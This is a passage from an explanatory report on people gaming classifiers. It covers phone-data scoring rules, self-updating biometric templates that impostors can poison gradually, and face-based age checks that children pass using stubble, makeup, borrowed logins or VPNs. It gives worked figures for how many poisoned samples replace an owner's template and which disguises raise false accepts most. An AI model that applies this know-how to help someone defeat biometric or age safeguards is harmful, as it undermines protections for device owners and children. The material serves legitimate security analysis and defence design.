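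Gaming can also make a rule more accurate if the people the operator wants to reward find gaming easiest. Gaming then helps identify those people, so the robust method can give more weight to features that are easy to fake. In one of the simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, gaming reduced the standard rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule reduced it further to 10.4. When the people who deserved the reward found gaming harder, which seems more likely in fraud detection, the error was 80.1 under the standard rule and 29.5 under the robust one.

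### Which behaviour was cheap to change

The researchers estimated $c_j$ for each behaviour from the single-behaviour payments. The last column shows how much the model predicts a typical person would change each behaviour if each action paid 1 cent.

| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost (cents per action squared) | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
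| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the user | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and simple counts were easier to change than complicated measures such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. Björkegren and colleagues also conclude that outgoing communication is easier to fake than incoming. The difference is clear for calls, but the figures for outgoing and incoming texts are almost the same, perhaps because people who send more texts get more replies. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, possibly to ask friends to ring them.

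The individual estimates are rough. A direct comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gives 24.5 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16.1. The evidence that people responded at all is much stronger (p < 0.001 when the researchers tested the behaviours together). The estimation method also pushes costs upwards when the data are weak, so the very high costs it gives for some behaviours, such as average call length, mainly show that the researchers couldn't detect a reliable response.

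Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than others, so most of the variation had other causes, which the researchers didn't observe. The 9% estimate is also fragile. When Björkegren and colleagues repeatedly re-estimated it from a single random week per person, the average result had the opposite sign, though results varied widely from draw to draw.

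Few operators can pay people to game their system for months. The researchers therefore tested a cheaper method, a survey in which 13 experts and 158 online workers predicted how Kenyans would respond to payments. Their answers implied that calls cost about 1.4 times as much to fake as texts, whereas the ratio measured in the experiment was about 14. The correlation between the survey and experimental cost estimates was only 0.30.

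Such rough guesses may still be useful. In a simulation, a rule built from the survey's costs achieved about 80% of the robust rule's improvement for income but none for intelligence. LASSO restricted to the costlier half of the behaviours achieved about 96% of the improvement for income but did slightly worse than ordinary LASSO for intelligence. An operator who knows roughly which features are easy to fake may get much of the benefit without the full method, at least for some targets. Nobody paid participants under either rule, and the simulation assumes the costs from the experiment are correct.

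### What disclosure cost

For income, the standard rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made, ignored texts received, and deducted 0.11 cents for each text sent and 0.12 cents for each evening text. Both rules had at most three features so that participants could read them on a small screen.

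The typical errors across all targets were:

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Rule disclosed, as the model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points, rough 95% range 11% to 34%). Disclosing the robust rule instead would give an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points, rough 95% range 1% to 18%). Switching rules therefore avoids 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, but the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

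Once both rules were public, the robust rule was more accurate by 51 cents (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be chance (p = 0.495), since it was based on only 164 weekly observations.

Secrecy worked in this experiment because people guessed badly. When they knew only the target, 61% of their estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When the rules were disclosed, 75% went in the rewarded direction. Colombian families who asked interviewers to record a poorer address had an easier guess to make, whereas few people would guess that a phone app associates high income with sending fewer texts.

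The model overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting that it would reach $7.78. Its prediction for the robust rule was much more accurate. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming rather than by forecasting exactly how much gaming will occur. When the model left out differences in people's gaming ability, it ranked the disclosed rules by error no better than a model in which nobody responds to the rules.

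The loss for an ordinary target is probably smaller than 23%. The researchers chose targets for which the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare, and they acknowledge that this favours targets sensitive to gaming. They added this criterion after registering their study plan.

Another check gives a less clear result. It covers only participants whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in their rule, and who therefore hadn't practised them. The disclosed robust rule again had a smaller error than the disclosed standard rule, $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule's error in this group was higher when the rule was hidden, at $5.12. That figure is very noisy, with a standard error of 45 cents, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes the finding that disclosure does harm.

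Phone use was also a poor predictor to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the differences in income and intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have been only 1% or 2% less accurate than using the phone data. For targets this hard to predict, a 23% loss would cancel the whole benefit of having a rule.

### From payment errors to false accepts

The experiment doesn't measure false accepts, because the app never accepted or refused anyone. Its error measure also counts a $2 overpayment the same as a $2 underpayment. When the rules were disclosed, payments averaged $3.96 under the standard rule and $3.54 under the robust one. This is consistent with gamers gaining more under the standard rule, but average pay is not a false accept rate.

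The measured costs can at least give a rough idea of a user's reach when there is a threshold. With quadratic costs, changing one behaviour by $d$ costs $\tfrac12 c\,d^2$, so someone who values acceptance at $g$ will go as far as

$$d = \sqrt{2g/c}.$$

At the estimated costs, a borrower who plans never to repay a $4.80 loan would send up to 166 extra texts to get it, or make up to 45 extra calls, or arrange to receive up to 29 more. A typical person in the study sent about 55 texts a week, so a threshold on texts would keep out hardly anyone who knew about it. For a loan worth 100 times as much, she would change her behaviour up to ten times as much. These figures extrapolate from small payments and assume that costs remain quadratic. Björkegren and colleagues found that behaviour did rise roughly in line with the payment, though people responded less to deductions than to rewards.

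Manipulation costs would be different in real fraud. The app invited participants to change their behaviour, so the estimates leave out the risk of prosecution or a ban, and real fraudsters might manipulate less than the estimates suggest. But they might also manipulate more, because a top prize of $10 gave participants little reason to buy equipment or write software, whereas the swindler with 30 SIM cards evidently thought such an investment worthwhile.

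Each challenge also lasted less than a week, so the results mostly capture people's first response to a rule. Participants had little time to find better tricks or learn them from one another, and they couldn't keep testing a hidden rule until they understood it, as spammers can. If a real rule stayed in use for months, the loss from disclosure might grow, and the advantage of secrecy would probably shrink.

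Nobody has tested the robust estimator in the field on anything more complicated than a weighted sum of three features. Participants could see exactly what one more call was worth, which isn't possible with a neural network whose response to one feature depends on all the others. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that people approximate complicated rules with simple ones, and that it may be enough to make the rule robust to those approximations. Manipulation costs also change over time. If a phone company halves the price of calls, calls become cheaper to fake, and a rule fitted to the old costs will give them too much weight.

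## Biometric templates that update themselves

People can't change their faces to pass a check as easily as they can send more texts, but faces, voices and typing rhythms do change over time. Some biometric systems therefore keep updating each person's template with samples from later sign-ins. This reduces false rejects but gives impostors a new way in. In the standard model, a user who scores below the threshold has to make up the whole shortfall at once. If the template shifts a little towards every sample that passes, an impostor can make up the shortfall in small steps, with less disguise needed each time.

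### Why templates go out of date

*A New Protocol to Evaluate the Resistance of Template Update Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2013) gives several reasons why templates age. The system may have collected too few samples at enrolment, the person's appearance may change, or she may get used to the device. Someone who types the same password every day, for example, gets faster at it. An operator could re-enrol everyone at regular intervals, but staff would have to check each person's identity again, which is expensive.

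Face recognition similarity scores seem to fall slowly as adults age. For *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025), Schulz, Funk and colleagues photographed volunteers at a German test centre for more than two and a half years. One commercial algorithm gave photographs of the same person an average similarity of 0.99 out of 1, and photographs of different people 0.06. Similarity to a person's first photograph fell by an average of only 0.009 in the first year and 0.016 by the third. A realistic threshold for accepting a match would be about 0.755, so the algorithm was far from rejecting anyone. However, these were studio photographs in constant light, and scores from open-source algorithms fell faster.

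Young children's faces are much harder to recognise. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the best result after enrolment came at the second session, when an algorithm accepted 47.55% of genuine samples at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Irises are far more stable. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) reports false rejects below 0.5% throughout nine years of childhood and adolescence.

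The evidence on typing is mixed. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, analysed 133 people who typed the same phrase over 110 days, and found that timing changed significantly for 66.7% of them. Yet the equal error rate of a simple recognition method stayed at about 18.5% over 90 days. On another typing dataset, a model was 95.0% accurate when its training data included samples from the later session, but 86.4% accurate when it was trained only on the earlier session. A test before launch can therefore miss the effect of ageing if it mixes old and new samples.

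The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. In the earlier two-bell-curve example, it was 15.9%. Researchers like this measure because it lets them compare systems without choosing a threshold for each. But they find the equal-error threshold afterwards, when they know who everyone was. If everyone in that example games the classifier equally, the threshold moves with their scores and the rate stays at 15.9%, even though false accepts at the old threshold nearly double.

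### Accepting a sample and learning from it

A self-updating system measures how similar each sample is to the template and lets the person in if the similarity meets an accept threshold. It can then use an update threshold to decide whether to add the sample to the template. If the update threshold is higher and the similarity falls between the two, the system lets the person in but leaves the template unchanged.

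The operator also has to decide what happens to old samples. The system can keep them all, so that each new sample matters less than the one before, or give recent samples a fixed weight. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (2026) describes a system that stores separate views of a face. In its simulations, the store stops growing after five to ten matches. This saves memory, but one early false accept could then make up a sizeable share of a person's stored views.

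Some systems ask for further proof of identity before they update a template. Microsoft's Windows Hello, for example, requires a PIN or password, according to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019). Most people would find frequent requests tiresome, so updating without asking is more convenient.

### How Face ID updates a face

Face ID, which unlocks iPhones, updates in both ways. According to *Facial matching security*, in Apple's current security guide, Face ID may keep a numerical description of the new scan after a successful match if the scan is good enough. It uses that description for a limited number of further matches, then discards it.

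Face ID can also learn from a failed match. If the scan was close to the template and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another scan and adds it to the enrolled data. The update threshold is lower than the accept threshold because the passcode provides additional evidence of the user's identity. This lets the template adapt to a sudden change, such as a shaved beard, that would otherwise lock the owner out.

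Face ID discards what it learned this way after a limited number of matches, or earlier if the user stops matching against it. Resetting Face ID also deletes this data. Apple doesn't publish the number of matches or the threshold for a close failure. Face ID uses a separate neural network to detect photographs and masks, which is a kind of liveness check.

Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person can unlock someone's phone at less than one in a million, with one enrolled appearance. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. If the attempts were independent, a random stranger would have less than a one in 200,000 chance of unlocking the phone. The risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. Relatives are also the most likely to know the passcode, so they are the most likely to have their features added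 to someone else's template.

### Two brothers and a ten-year-old

This apparently happened within days of the November 2017 release of the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* describes a video in which a man sets up Face ID and hands the phone to his brother. The phone refuses the brother at first, then unlocks when he puts on black-rimmed glasses. In a follow-up video, the brothers said the phone began accepting the second brother only after they had entered the passcode several times following failed scans. The evidence is home video, but it fits Apple's description of how Face ID learns from close failures.

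Entering the passcode showed only that the person holding the phone knew it, but Face ID used it as evidence that the face belonged to the owner. The brothers seem to have created these false labels by accident. A spam filter that retrains on its own verdicts has a similar problem with false labels.

iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* argues that the second brother had trained the system, not tricked it, and that anyone with the passcode already has full access to the phone. That is true as long as the passcode stays the same. But a change of passcode isn't among the events that Apple lists as deleting learned face data. A relative who once knew the passcode might therefore be able to unlock the phone with his face for some time after the owner changes it.

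A second case from that month looks similar but probably has a different cause. *Mom's iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old's Face* (Korosec, 2017) reports that a boy unlocked his mother's new phone. According to MacRumors, he unlocked it the first time he looked at it, just after she had set up Face ID, and could then do so consistently. His parents said that nobody had entered the passcode after a failed scan.

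Face ID can also learn from successful matches, and the boy had several, so MacRumors' conclusion that it never learned his face doesn't quite follow. But learning can't explain his first success. When his mother enrolled again, he couldn't unlock the phone. When she enrolled once more, in the same indoor night-time lighting as the first time, he could again. The conditions at enrolment therefore seem to have mattered more than anything Face ID learned later.

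Close relatives can cause false accepts even when the template never changes. Schulz and colleagues compared about 6.1 million pairs of photographs of different people. At a realistic threshold, a commercial algorithm made 24 false accepts, all between identical twins. Twins had an average similarity of 0.964, while two photographs of the same twin averaged 0.994. A much stricter threshold could in principle tell twins apart, but it would probably reject many genuine users, because ordinary photographs vary far more than studio ones.

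### How twenty samples can replace the owner

In a simple model, the template is a point, and the system accepts any sample within distance 1 of it. After each accepted sample $x_n$, the template's centre $c_n$ moves one tenth of the way towards it:

$$c_{n+1}=c_n+\tfrac{1}{10}(x_n-c_n).$$

Suppose the owner's face starts at the centre and moves by 0.02 between sign-ins. With a fixed template, the system would start to reject her after 50 sign-ins. The updating template stays about 0.2 behind her face, so she always passes.

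Suppose the owner's face stays at 0, and an impostor whose natural face is at 3 can produce samples at the edge of what the system accepts, always on his side of the centre. Each sample is at distance 1 from the centre, so it moves the centre 0.1 towards him.

| Impostor's samples so far | Position of the centre | Distance to the owner | Distance to the impostor's natural face | Who can pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
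| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Owner |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Owner |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | Neither |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Impostor |

The impostor's first sample has to be a distance of 2 from his natural face, but his twentieth has to be only 0.1 away. After that he needs no disguise. The start is difficult because he must already look enough like the owner to be within distance 1 of her.

The attack works this well only if the owner stays away. Each time she signs in, she moves the centre a tenth of the way back to 0. If she signs in once after each of the impostor's samples, the centre never gets past 1, because there her step back cancels his step forward. She can therefore always sign in, and an impostor at 3 always needs a disguise. An impostor at 1.9 can still get in without one, but only after 22 samples instead of nine.

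If he submits two samples for each of her sign-ins, her samples don't move the centre back far enough to stop him. The centre passes 1 after his fourteenth sample, and the system starts to refuse her. Refused samples don't move the centre, so hers no longer counter his, and he needs only ten more. Poisoning should therefore be harder on a phone that its owner unlocks all day than on an account she uses once a month. The owner may also notice that the system no longer recognises her and enrol again, which undoes the attack.

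A stricter update threshold slows the impostor but can also lock out the owner. If the system learns only from samples within distance 0.5, the impostor needs 40 samples instead of 20. But if the owner's appearance suddenly shifts by 0.7, the system still accepts her without learning her new appearance, so a further shift of 0.4 in the same direction locks her out. With a single threshold of 1 for both accepting and updating, the template would have adapted to her new appearance.

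### Poisoning experiments

Researchers began to test such attacks on biometric systems around 2012. *Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks* (Wang, Serwadda and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack on systems that recognise people by how they type. The attack used artificial keystrokes that at first resembled the victim's and then changed gradually towards a chosen target. The systems' equal error rates rose from 9.9–18.9% to 19.1–63.6%, depending on the target, and a rate above 50% is worse than chance.

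Giot and colleagues think these results would be lower for a better-designed system, because the one under attack learned from every sample it accepted. A separate update threshold would have excluded some of the artificial samples.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, used separate thresholds for accepting a face and for updating the template. They took 60 webcam photographs of each of 40 people and built each person's template from ten of them. They used a second set of photographs to set the accept threshold at a false accept rate of 1% and the update threshold at 0%. They then simulated an impostor who presents a series of printed faces to the camera, each slightly more like his own than the last.

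After five such samples, the system accepted the impostor's real face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, while still accepting the owner almost as often as before. After ten, it accepted the impostor about half the time for most victims and accepted the owner much less often. The strict update threshold didn't stop the attack, because the impostor could design samples to meet it.

These figures assume that the impostor knew the template and both thresholds, and that the owner never signed in during the attack. Face recognition was also much weaker then, and even before the attack the system accepted several owners less than half the time.

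The attack was much slower when the system kept every old sample, because each new sample then moves the template less than the one before. In the simple model, if the template starts as an average of ten samples and keeps growing, the impostor's first sample moves it by one eleventh, the next by one twelfth, and so on. He then needs 68 samples instead of 20 to move the centre by 2, and about 560 instead of 40 to move it by 4. But the template is also slower to follow real changes in the owner's face. Biggio and colleagues also found that halving the number of photographs at enrolment halved the number of samples the impostor needed.

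Lovisotto and colleagues object that an attacker who can get a printed photograph past the camera hardly needs to poison the template, since he can use a photograph of the owner. Poisoning would still let him get in later with his bare face, but the objection shows that the attack matters mostly where outright copies of the owner's face fail. Their simulated impostor therefore wears glasses with a coloured pattern, designed to make his face resemble the victim's to a neural network. He has one photograph of the victim and doesn't know the template.

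They tested 1,000 pairs of impostors and victims on modern face recognition networks. The system added every sample it accepted to those it had already stored. They counted an attack as a success if the system then accepted more than half of the impostor's photographs without the glasses. When the system compared each face with the average of its stored samples, at most 4% of attacks had succeeded after one attempt and 77% to 97% after ten, depending on the network.

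When the system instead compared each face with the nearest stored sample, 38% to 61% of attacks succeeded after one attempt and at least 93% after three. In the simple model, an impostor at 3 would need two samples instead of 20, because samples at 1 and 2 would connect him to the owner at 0. The owner would still pass because her own samples stay in the template.

Impostors succeeded much less often, around 15% of the time, when they didn't know which network the system used. Lovisotto and colleagues also tested digitally altered photographs, so nobody wore the glasses in front of a camera. Their tests don't show that Face ID is vulnerable. They call its update policy similar to the one they attacked, but according to Apple's guide, Face ID discards learned scans after a limited number of matches. Face ID also uses depth and infrared images, not ordinary photographs.

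The attacks barely changed the system's other errors. Owners could still get in, and other impostors mostly couldn't. An operator watching average error rates would see little change, because a poisoned template may admit only one additional person. In the 2012 face experiment, by contrast, recent samples replaced the owner's.

Gradual poisoning also works outside biometrics. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a system that recognises satellites by small quirks in their radio signals. Depending on the method, the system may accept the attacker's transmitter alongside the real one or in place of it.

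### Strict and permissive updating

Giot and colleagues measured the downside of a strict update threshold when impostors make no special effort. They used typing samples from 51 people who each typed the same password 400 times over eight sessions. The impostors were other people in the dataset, typing as they normally did, and they made 30% to 80% of the attempts.

The permissive threshold made the false accept and false reject rates equal at enrolment. The strict threshold let only 1% of impostor samples match. The results below are for tests in which impostors made at most half of the attempts.

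| Update threshold | Impostor samples the system learned from | Genuine samples it failed to learn from | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Under 10% | Under 26% | Much lower than without updates |
| Strict | Under 0.1% | Over 84% | Slightly lower than without updates |

If a session has 50 genuine samples and 50 from impostors, then at these rates the permissive system learns from at least 37 genuine samples and fewer than five impostor samples. The strict system learns from no more than eight genuine samples and almost certainly no impostor samples. It is safer, but its template hardly keeps up with changes in the owner's biometrics. In an extreme case, Biggio and colleagues used an update threshold so strict that most people's templates never changed in normal use.

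Permissive updating gave lower equal error rates than strict updating even when 80% of attempts came from impostors. Giot and colleagues suggest that the genuine samples used to update the template made up for the false ones. It probably also helped that the impostors were different people with different typing styles, so their samples shifted the template in different directions. A single impostor whose samples all shifted it the same way would do more damage, and the researchers warn that such attacks need further defences.

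So the best update threshold depends on whether the operator expects careless impostors or patient ones. Asking for a passcode avoids some of this trade-off, because the system can then learn from samples that look quite different from the template. But the passcode has to be secret from people who look like the owner, which it wasn't in the case of the two brothers.

### Watching the direction of updates

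Another option is to keep a permissive threshold and look for signs of poisoning in the sequence of updates. An impostor has to push the template towards his own face, whereas the owner's samples vary in many directions. Lovisotto and colleagues measure this with the angle $\theta$ between two successive updates. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the template's centre and update $i$, then

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_{i+1}\rVert}.$$

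This value is 1 if both updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector raises an alarm when the value is too high, and the system then removes the suspicious samples.

The detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system still accepted the impostor's bare face less than 6% of the time. Its equal error rate across all genuine changes was 5% to 8%, depending on the network. For people who wore glasses or sunglasses, it was 11% to 15%, because glasses shift every photograph of a face in much the same direction. The detector is therefore most likely to reject updates when the owner's appearance has changed consistently, which is when the template most needs updating.

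A single false alarm does little harm. If a phone updated its template once a day and the detector wrongly rejected 7.7% of updates, the phone would lose about 28 updates a year, but the owner could still unlock it each time. The real rate may be lower, because the test deliberately grouped genuine samples that shared a feature such as glasses or a beard.

The bigger uncertainty is how the detector would perform against impostors who know about it, because the test included no attacks designed to avoid it. An impostor could vary the direction of his samples, though his progress would be slower. In a doctoral dissertation on typing, Wang (2020) describes poisoning samples that combine slow change with random variation to get past the classifier, and proposes detecting them by the correlation between successive samples.

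Earlier defences had other weaknesses. One discards a series of updates if they quickly move the template too far, so it can also discard legitimate updates when the owner grows a moustache. Another checks for a rise in false rejects, but the attack with coloured glasses barely caused one. This second defence also needs a separate set of samples known to come from the owner, which a phone doesn't usually have.

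Dibya and colleagues propose what they call a trust anchor for typing. Their system adjusts a small part of the model as people's typing changes, and chooses among possible adjustments by

$$F=\text{separation}-\lambda D.$$

Separation is how much further impostors' samples are from the template than genuine samples are, $D$ is the distance from the original anchor, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the system penalises that distance. The complete system's equal error rate was 3.77% on samples collected weeks or months after enrolment. The impostors in that test were other people typing the same phrase, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to gradual poisoning.

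If a hard limit anchored the centre in the simple model to within 0.5 of its position at enrolment, the system would never accept the impostor at 3 without a disguise, however many samples he submitted. It would always accept the owner as long as her face stayed at 0. But it would refuse her if her face really moved by more than 1.5, and she would have to enrol again. Schulz and colleagues recommend periodic re-enrolment anyway, as does *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (2025). Adult faces age slowly, so it probably needn't happen often.

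## Face scans that estimate age: how children pass as older

When a website scans a visitor's face to check her age, the software estimates her age and compares the estimate with a threshold. It doesn't compare the face with a template, because the site only needs to know whether she is old enough. A false accept is a child who passes as old enough. The child seems to have an easier task than an impostor trying to unlock a phone, because she can resemble anyone old enough rather than one particular person.

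These scans have become common. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, covers 32 pornography, social media and dating services, 91% of which offered face scans. Visitors to these services completed over 69 million age checks of all kinds between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. British rules on protecting children online took effect that July.

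### How a picture becomes an age

Some models output an age directly. Others assign a probability to each age group, and the software averages the groups' typical ages, weighted by those probabilities. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested seven models in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026). Two were general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, which they asked how old the person looked.

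Suppose a model gives a boy's face a 50% chance of belonging to the 3–9 age group, 40% for 10–19 and 10% for 20–29, and the typical ages in those groups are 6, 15 and 25. His estimated age is 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.1 × 25 = 11.5, so a site with a minimum age of 13 refuses him. If something about his face moves 10 percentage points from the youngest group to the oldest, the estimate rises to 13.4 and he passes, even though the model still gives only a 20% chance that he is in his twenties.

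### Average error and the buffer above the legal age

Researchers usually report accuracy as the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which estimates are too high or too low. Even when this error sounds small, many children close to the legal age can still pass. The table gives the share of people who would pass one scan if the legal age were 16, the average error were two years, and the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age.

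| Exact age | Threshold 16 | Threshold 17.5 | Threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 21.2% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 34.5% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 27.4% | 5.5% |
| 18 | 78.8% | 57.9% | 21.2% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.7% |

With the threshold at the legal age, a third of 15-year-olds pass. Operators therefore set a higher threshold, which Ofcom calls a challenge age, like the "Challenge 25" policy of British shops. Anyone who seems younger than the challenge age has to take a second check, such as showing an identity document. For a legal age of 16, the age-check company Yoti suggests a threshold of 17 or 17.5, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*.

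The buffer burdens the youngest people who are entitled to pass. At a threshold of 17.5, nearly three-quarters of those who have just turned 16 would need the second check, and Biometric Update reports that around 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Collecting documents also risks leaks. A breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photographs, which the contractor used to review appeals about age.

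The false accept rate also depends on the ages of the children who try. At a threshold of 17.5, it is 1.4% if every underage visitor is 12 and 15.9% if every one is 15. The rate could therefore rise just because older children started trying, even if no one learned a trick. A less accurate model also lets more children pass. The most accurate of the seven models that Sarridis and colleagues tested had an average error of 3.2 years, and with an error that large, about 27% of 15-year-olds would pass at 17.5.

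Average error doesn't show whether a model guesses too high or too low. In one collection of photographs, two of the seven models had the same average error of 3.3 years, but one accepted 15.1% of children aged 6 to 12 as at least 13, while the other accepted 3.8%. An operator who chose between them by average error alone could get about four times as many false accepts.

### What Australian teenagers learned

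On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Over the following weeks, Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues held five focus groups with 15 people aged 12 to 16 for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026). The title compares the participants with the "phone phreaks" of the 1960s, who learned to trick telephone networks into giving them free calls.

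The participants learned through trial and error, rumours, online searches and friends. They or people they knew had tried makeup, costumes and different lighting, or had asked someone older to do the scan. One 15-year-old had heard online that the software classifies anyone with facial hair as an adult. Another knew of videos that people show the camera instead of their own face.

Many participants didn't need to learn a workaround, because no platform stopped them. One 15-year-old had given TikTok his real age and kept his account. Others lost accounts but got them back within days, or opened new ones with a false birth date. They already knew how to do this, since platforms had long tried to keep out under-13s by asking for a date of birth. Participants had heard of VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, but found easier ways round the ban, as the standard model predicts.

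A few didn't try. One girl wasn't sure her parents would allow a face scan, and another thought she wouldn't look old enough.

The study can't show how common any of this was. Nansen and colleagues recruited a small group of middle-class, urban children through school newsletters, and many of the stories were about other people. The children also spoke in front of one another, which may have led some to exaggerate and others to stay quiet.

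A child who passes also cannot tell whether a trick helped. One 14-year-old boy passed a scan in the dark while trying to look serious. But in the example above, 21.2% of 14-year-olds pass at a threshold of 16 without trying anything. If they had tried a trick, they would have reason to credit it and recommend it to friends, so useless tricks can spread alongside the ones that work.

### What the 32% did

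Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a May 2026 report by a British organisation that advises families on online safety, found that 46% of children think age checks are easy to bypass and 17% think they are difficult. It draws on a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents. Internet Matters also found that 32% of the children had bypassed a check. The trade association for age-check companies, AVPA, gives the breakdown in AVPA's *Response to Internet Matters report*:

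| Method | Share of children | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | 13% | The site believed what the child typed |
| Someone else's login | 9% | The account belonged to another person |
| Someone else's device | 8% | The device belonged to another person |
| VPN | 7% | The child seemed to be in another country |

The shares add up to more than 32%, so some children must have used more than one method. The VPN figure is uncertain. Ofcom describes it as 7% of the children who had bypassed a check, which would be only about 2% of all children.

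These methods work even if the face classifier makes no mistakes. A perfectly accurate scan would not stop a child from using an account her mother had already verified. AVPA likewise argues that typing in a birth date is not an age check, and it compares borrowed logins to an adult buying restricted goods for a minor. Among parents, 26% had allowed their child to bypass a check and 17% had actively helped.

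In the report's best-known story, a mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and a platform then verified him as 15 from a face scan (Euronews, 2026). AVPA asked Internet Matters about such stories and learned that they came only from focus groups, so the survey doesn't estimate how many children have tried this or how often it works. The boy might also have passed without the moustache, because a model with an average error of two years would put about one in nine 12-year-olds at 15 or older.

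AVPA blames poor installations for any tricks that work, and argues that a drawn moustache should not defeat a credible liveness check. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, and the argument seems weak for the moustache trick. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, and a boy with a drawn moustache is a real person. The argument is better for photographs and video-game characters, which children have reportedly also used.

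Ofcom's own survey found much lower figures. It found that 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds knew how to get round checks that use a face scan, photo ID or credit card, and that 5% had done so in the past year. The question didn't cover typed birth dates, which probably explains part of the gap. The figures from both surveys may be too low because children don't like to admit to breaking rules.

### Drawn beards and lipstick

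Sarridis and colleagues tested disguises by digitally drawing beard stubble, a moustache, eye makeup or lipstick on photographs of people under the minimum age of 13. The photographs came from three public collections and were otherwise unchanged, so only the drawing could have changed the result. The table gives averages across the seven models and three collections, with false accept rates per photograph.

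| Change to the face | Correct refusals that became acceptances | False accept rate | Average change in estimated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.1% | – |
| Stubble | 20.8% | 28.8% | +2.9 years |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 19.3% | +1.6 years |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 13.2% | −0.2 years |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 12.1% | +0.1 years |

The rumour about facial hair was partly right, since stubble more than doubled the false accept rate. A drawn moustache had no effect on average, because it changed about as many results from accept to refuse as from refuse to accept. It made one model, MiVOLO, stricter, cutting its false accept rate from 19.6% to 13.3% in one collection.

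More realistic facial hair worked better. When the researchers used an image generator to add it, the false accept rate rose to 24.2% with moustaches and 42.9% with beards. A convincing false moustache might therefore fool a scan that a crude drawing would not.

The results also varied widely between models. Stubble overturned 61% of MiVOLO's correct refusals in two of the collections, but never more than 7.3% of LLaVA-1.6's. SigLIP2 was more sensitive to lipstick, which overturned up to 39.5% of its correct refusals. So a trick that works on one site may fail on another, and an operator that changes models may block one trick while making another more effective.

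Stubble could also make a buffer too small, even if it was large enough for errors on undisguised faces. In the earlier example, 8.1% of 14-year-olds pass at a threshold of 17.5. If stubble adds 2.9 years to their estimated ages, about 40% pass. The operator could raise the threshold by the same 2.9 years, which is the standard model's remedy, but then about 83% of undisguised 18-year-olds would need a second check.

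### Differences by sex and ethnicity

Sarridis and colleagues compared groups in one collection, where each of the four changes helped girls pass as older somewhat more often than boys. Eye makeup overturned 4.8% of correct refusals for girls and 2.4% for boys, while lipstick overturned 10.2% for girls and 7.8% for boys. The gap was only 1.3 percentage points for stubble and 0.1 for moustaches, so these differences may be due to chance.

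Differences by ethnicity were larger. Stubble overturned 24.0% of correct refusals for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for white and 13.9% for East Asian children. If real disguises had the same effect, a site would protect some groups of children less well than others, even with equal error rates on unaltered faces. Nansen and colleagues cite NIST evaluations of face-analysis systems that also found differences between demographic groups, some linked to skin tone. They add that the best age-estimation systems still make errors in both directions, especially near the legal age.

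### Why models rely on beards and makeup

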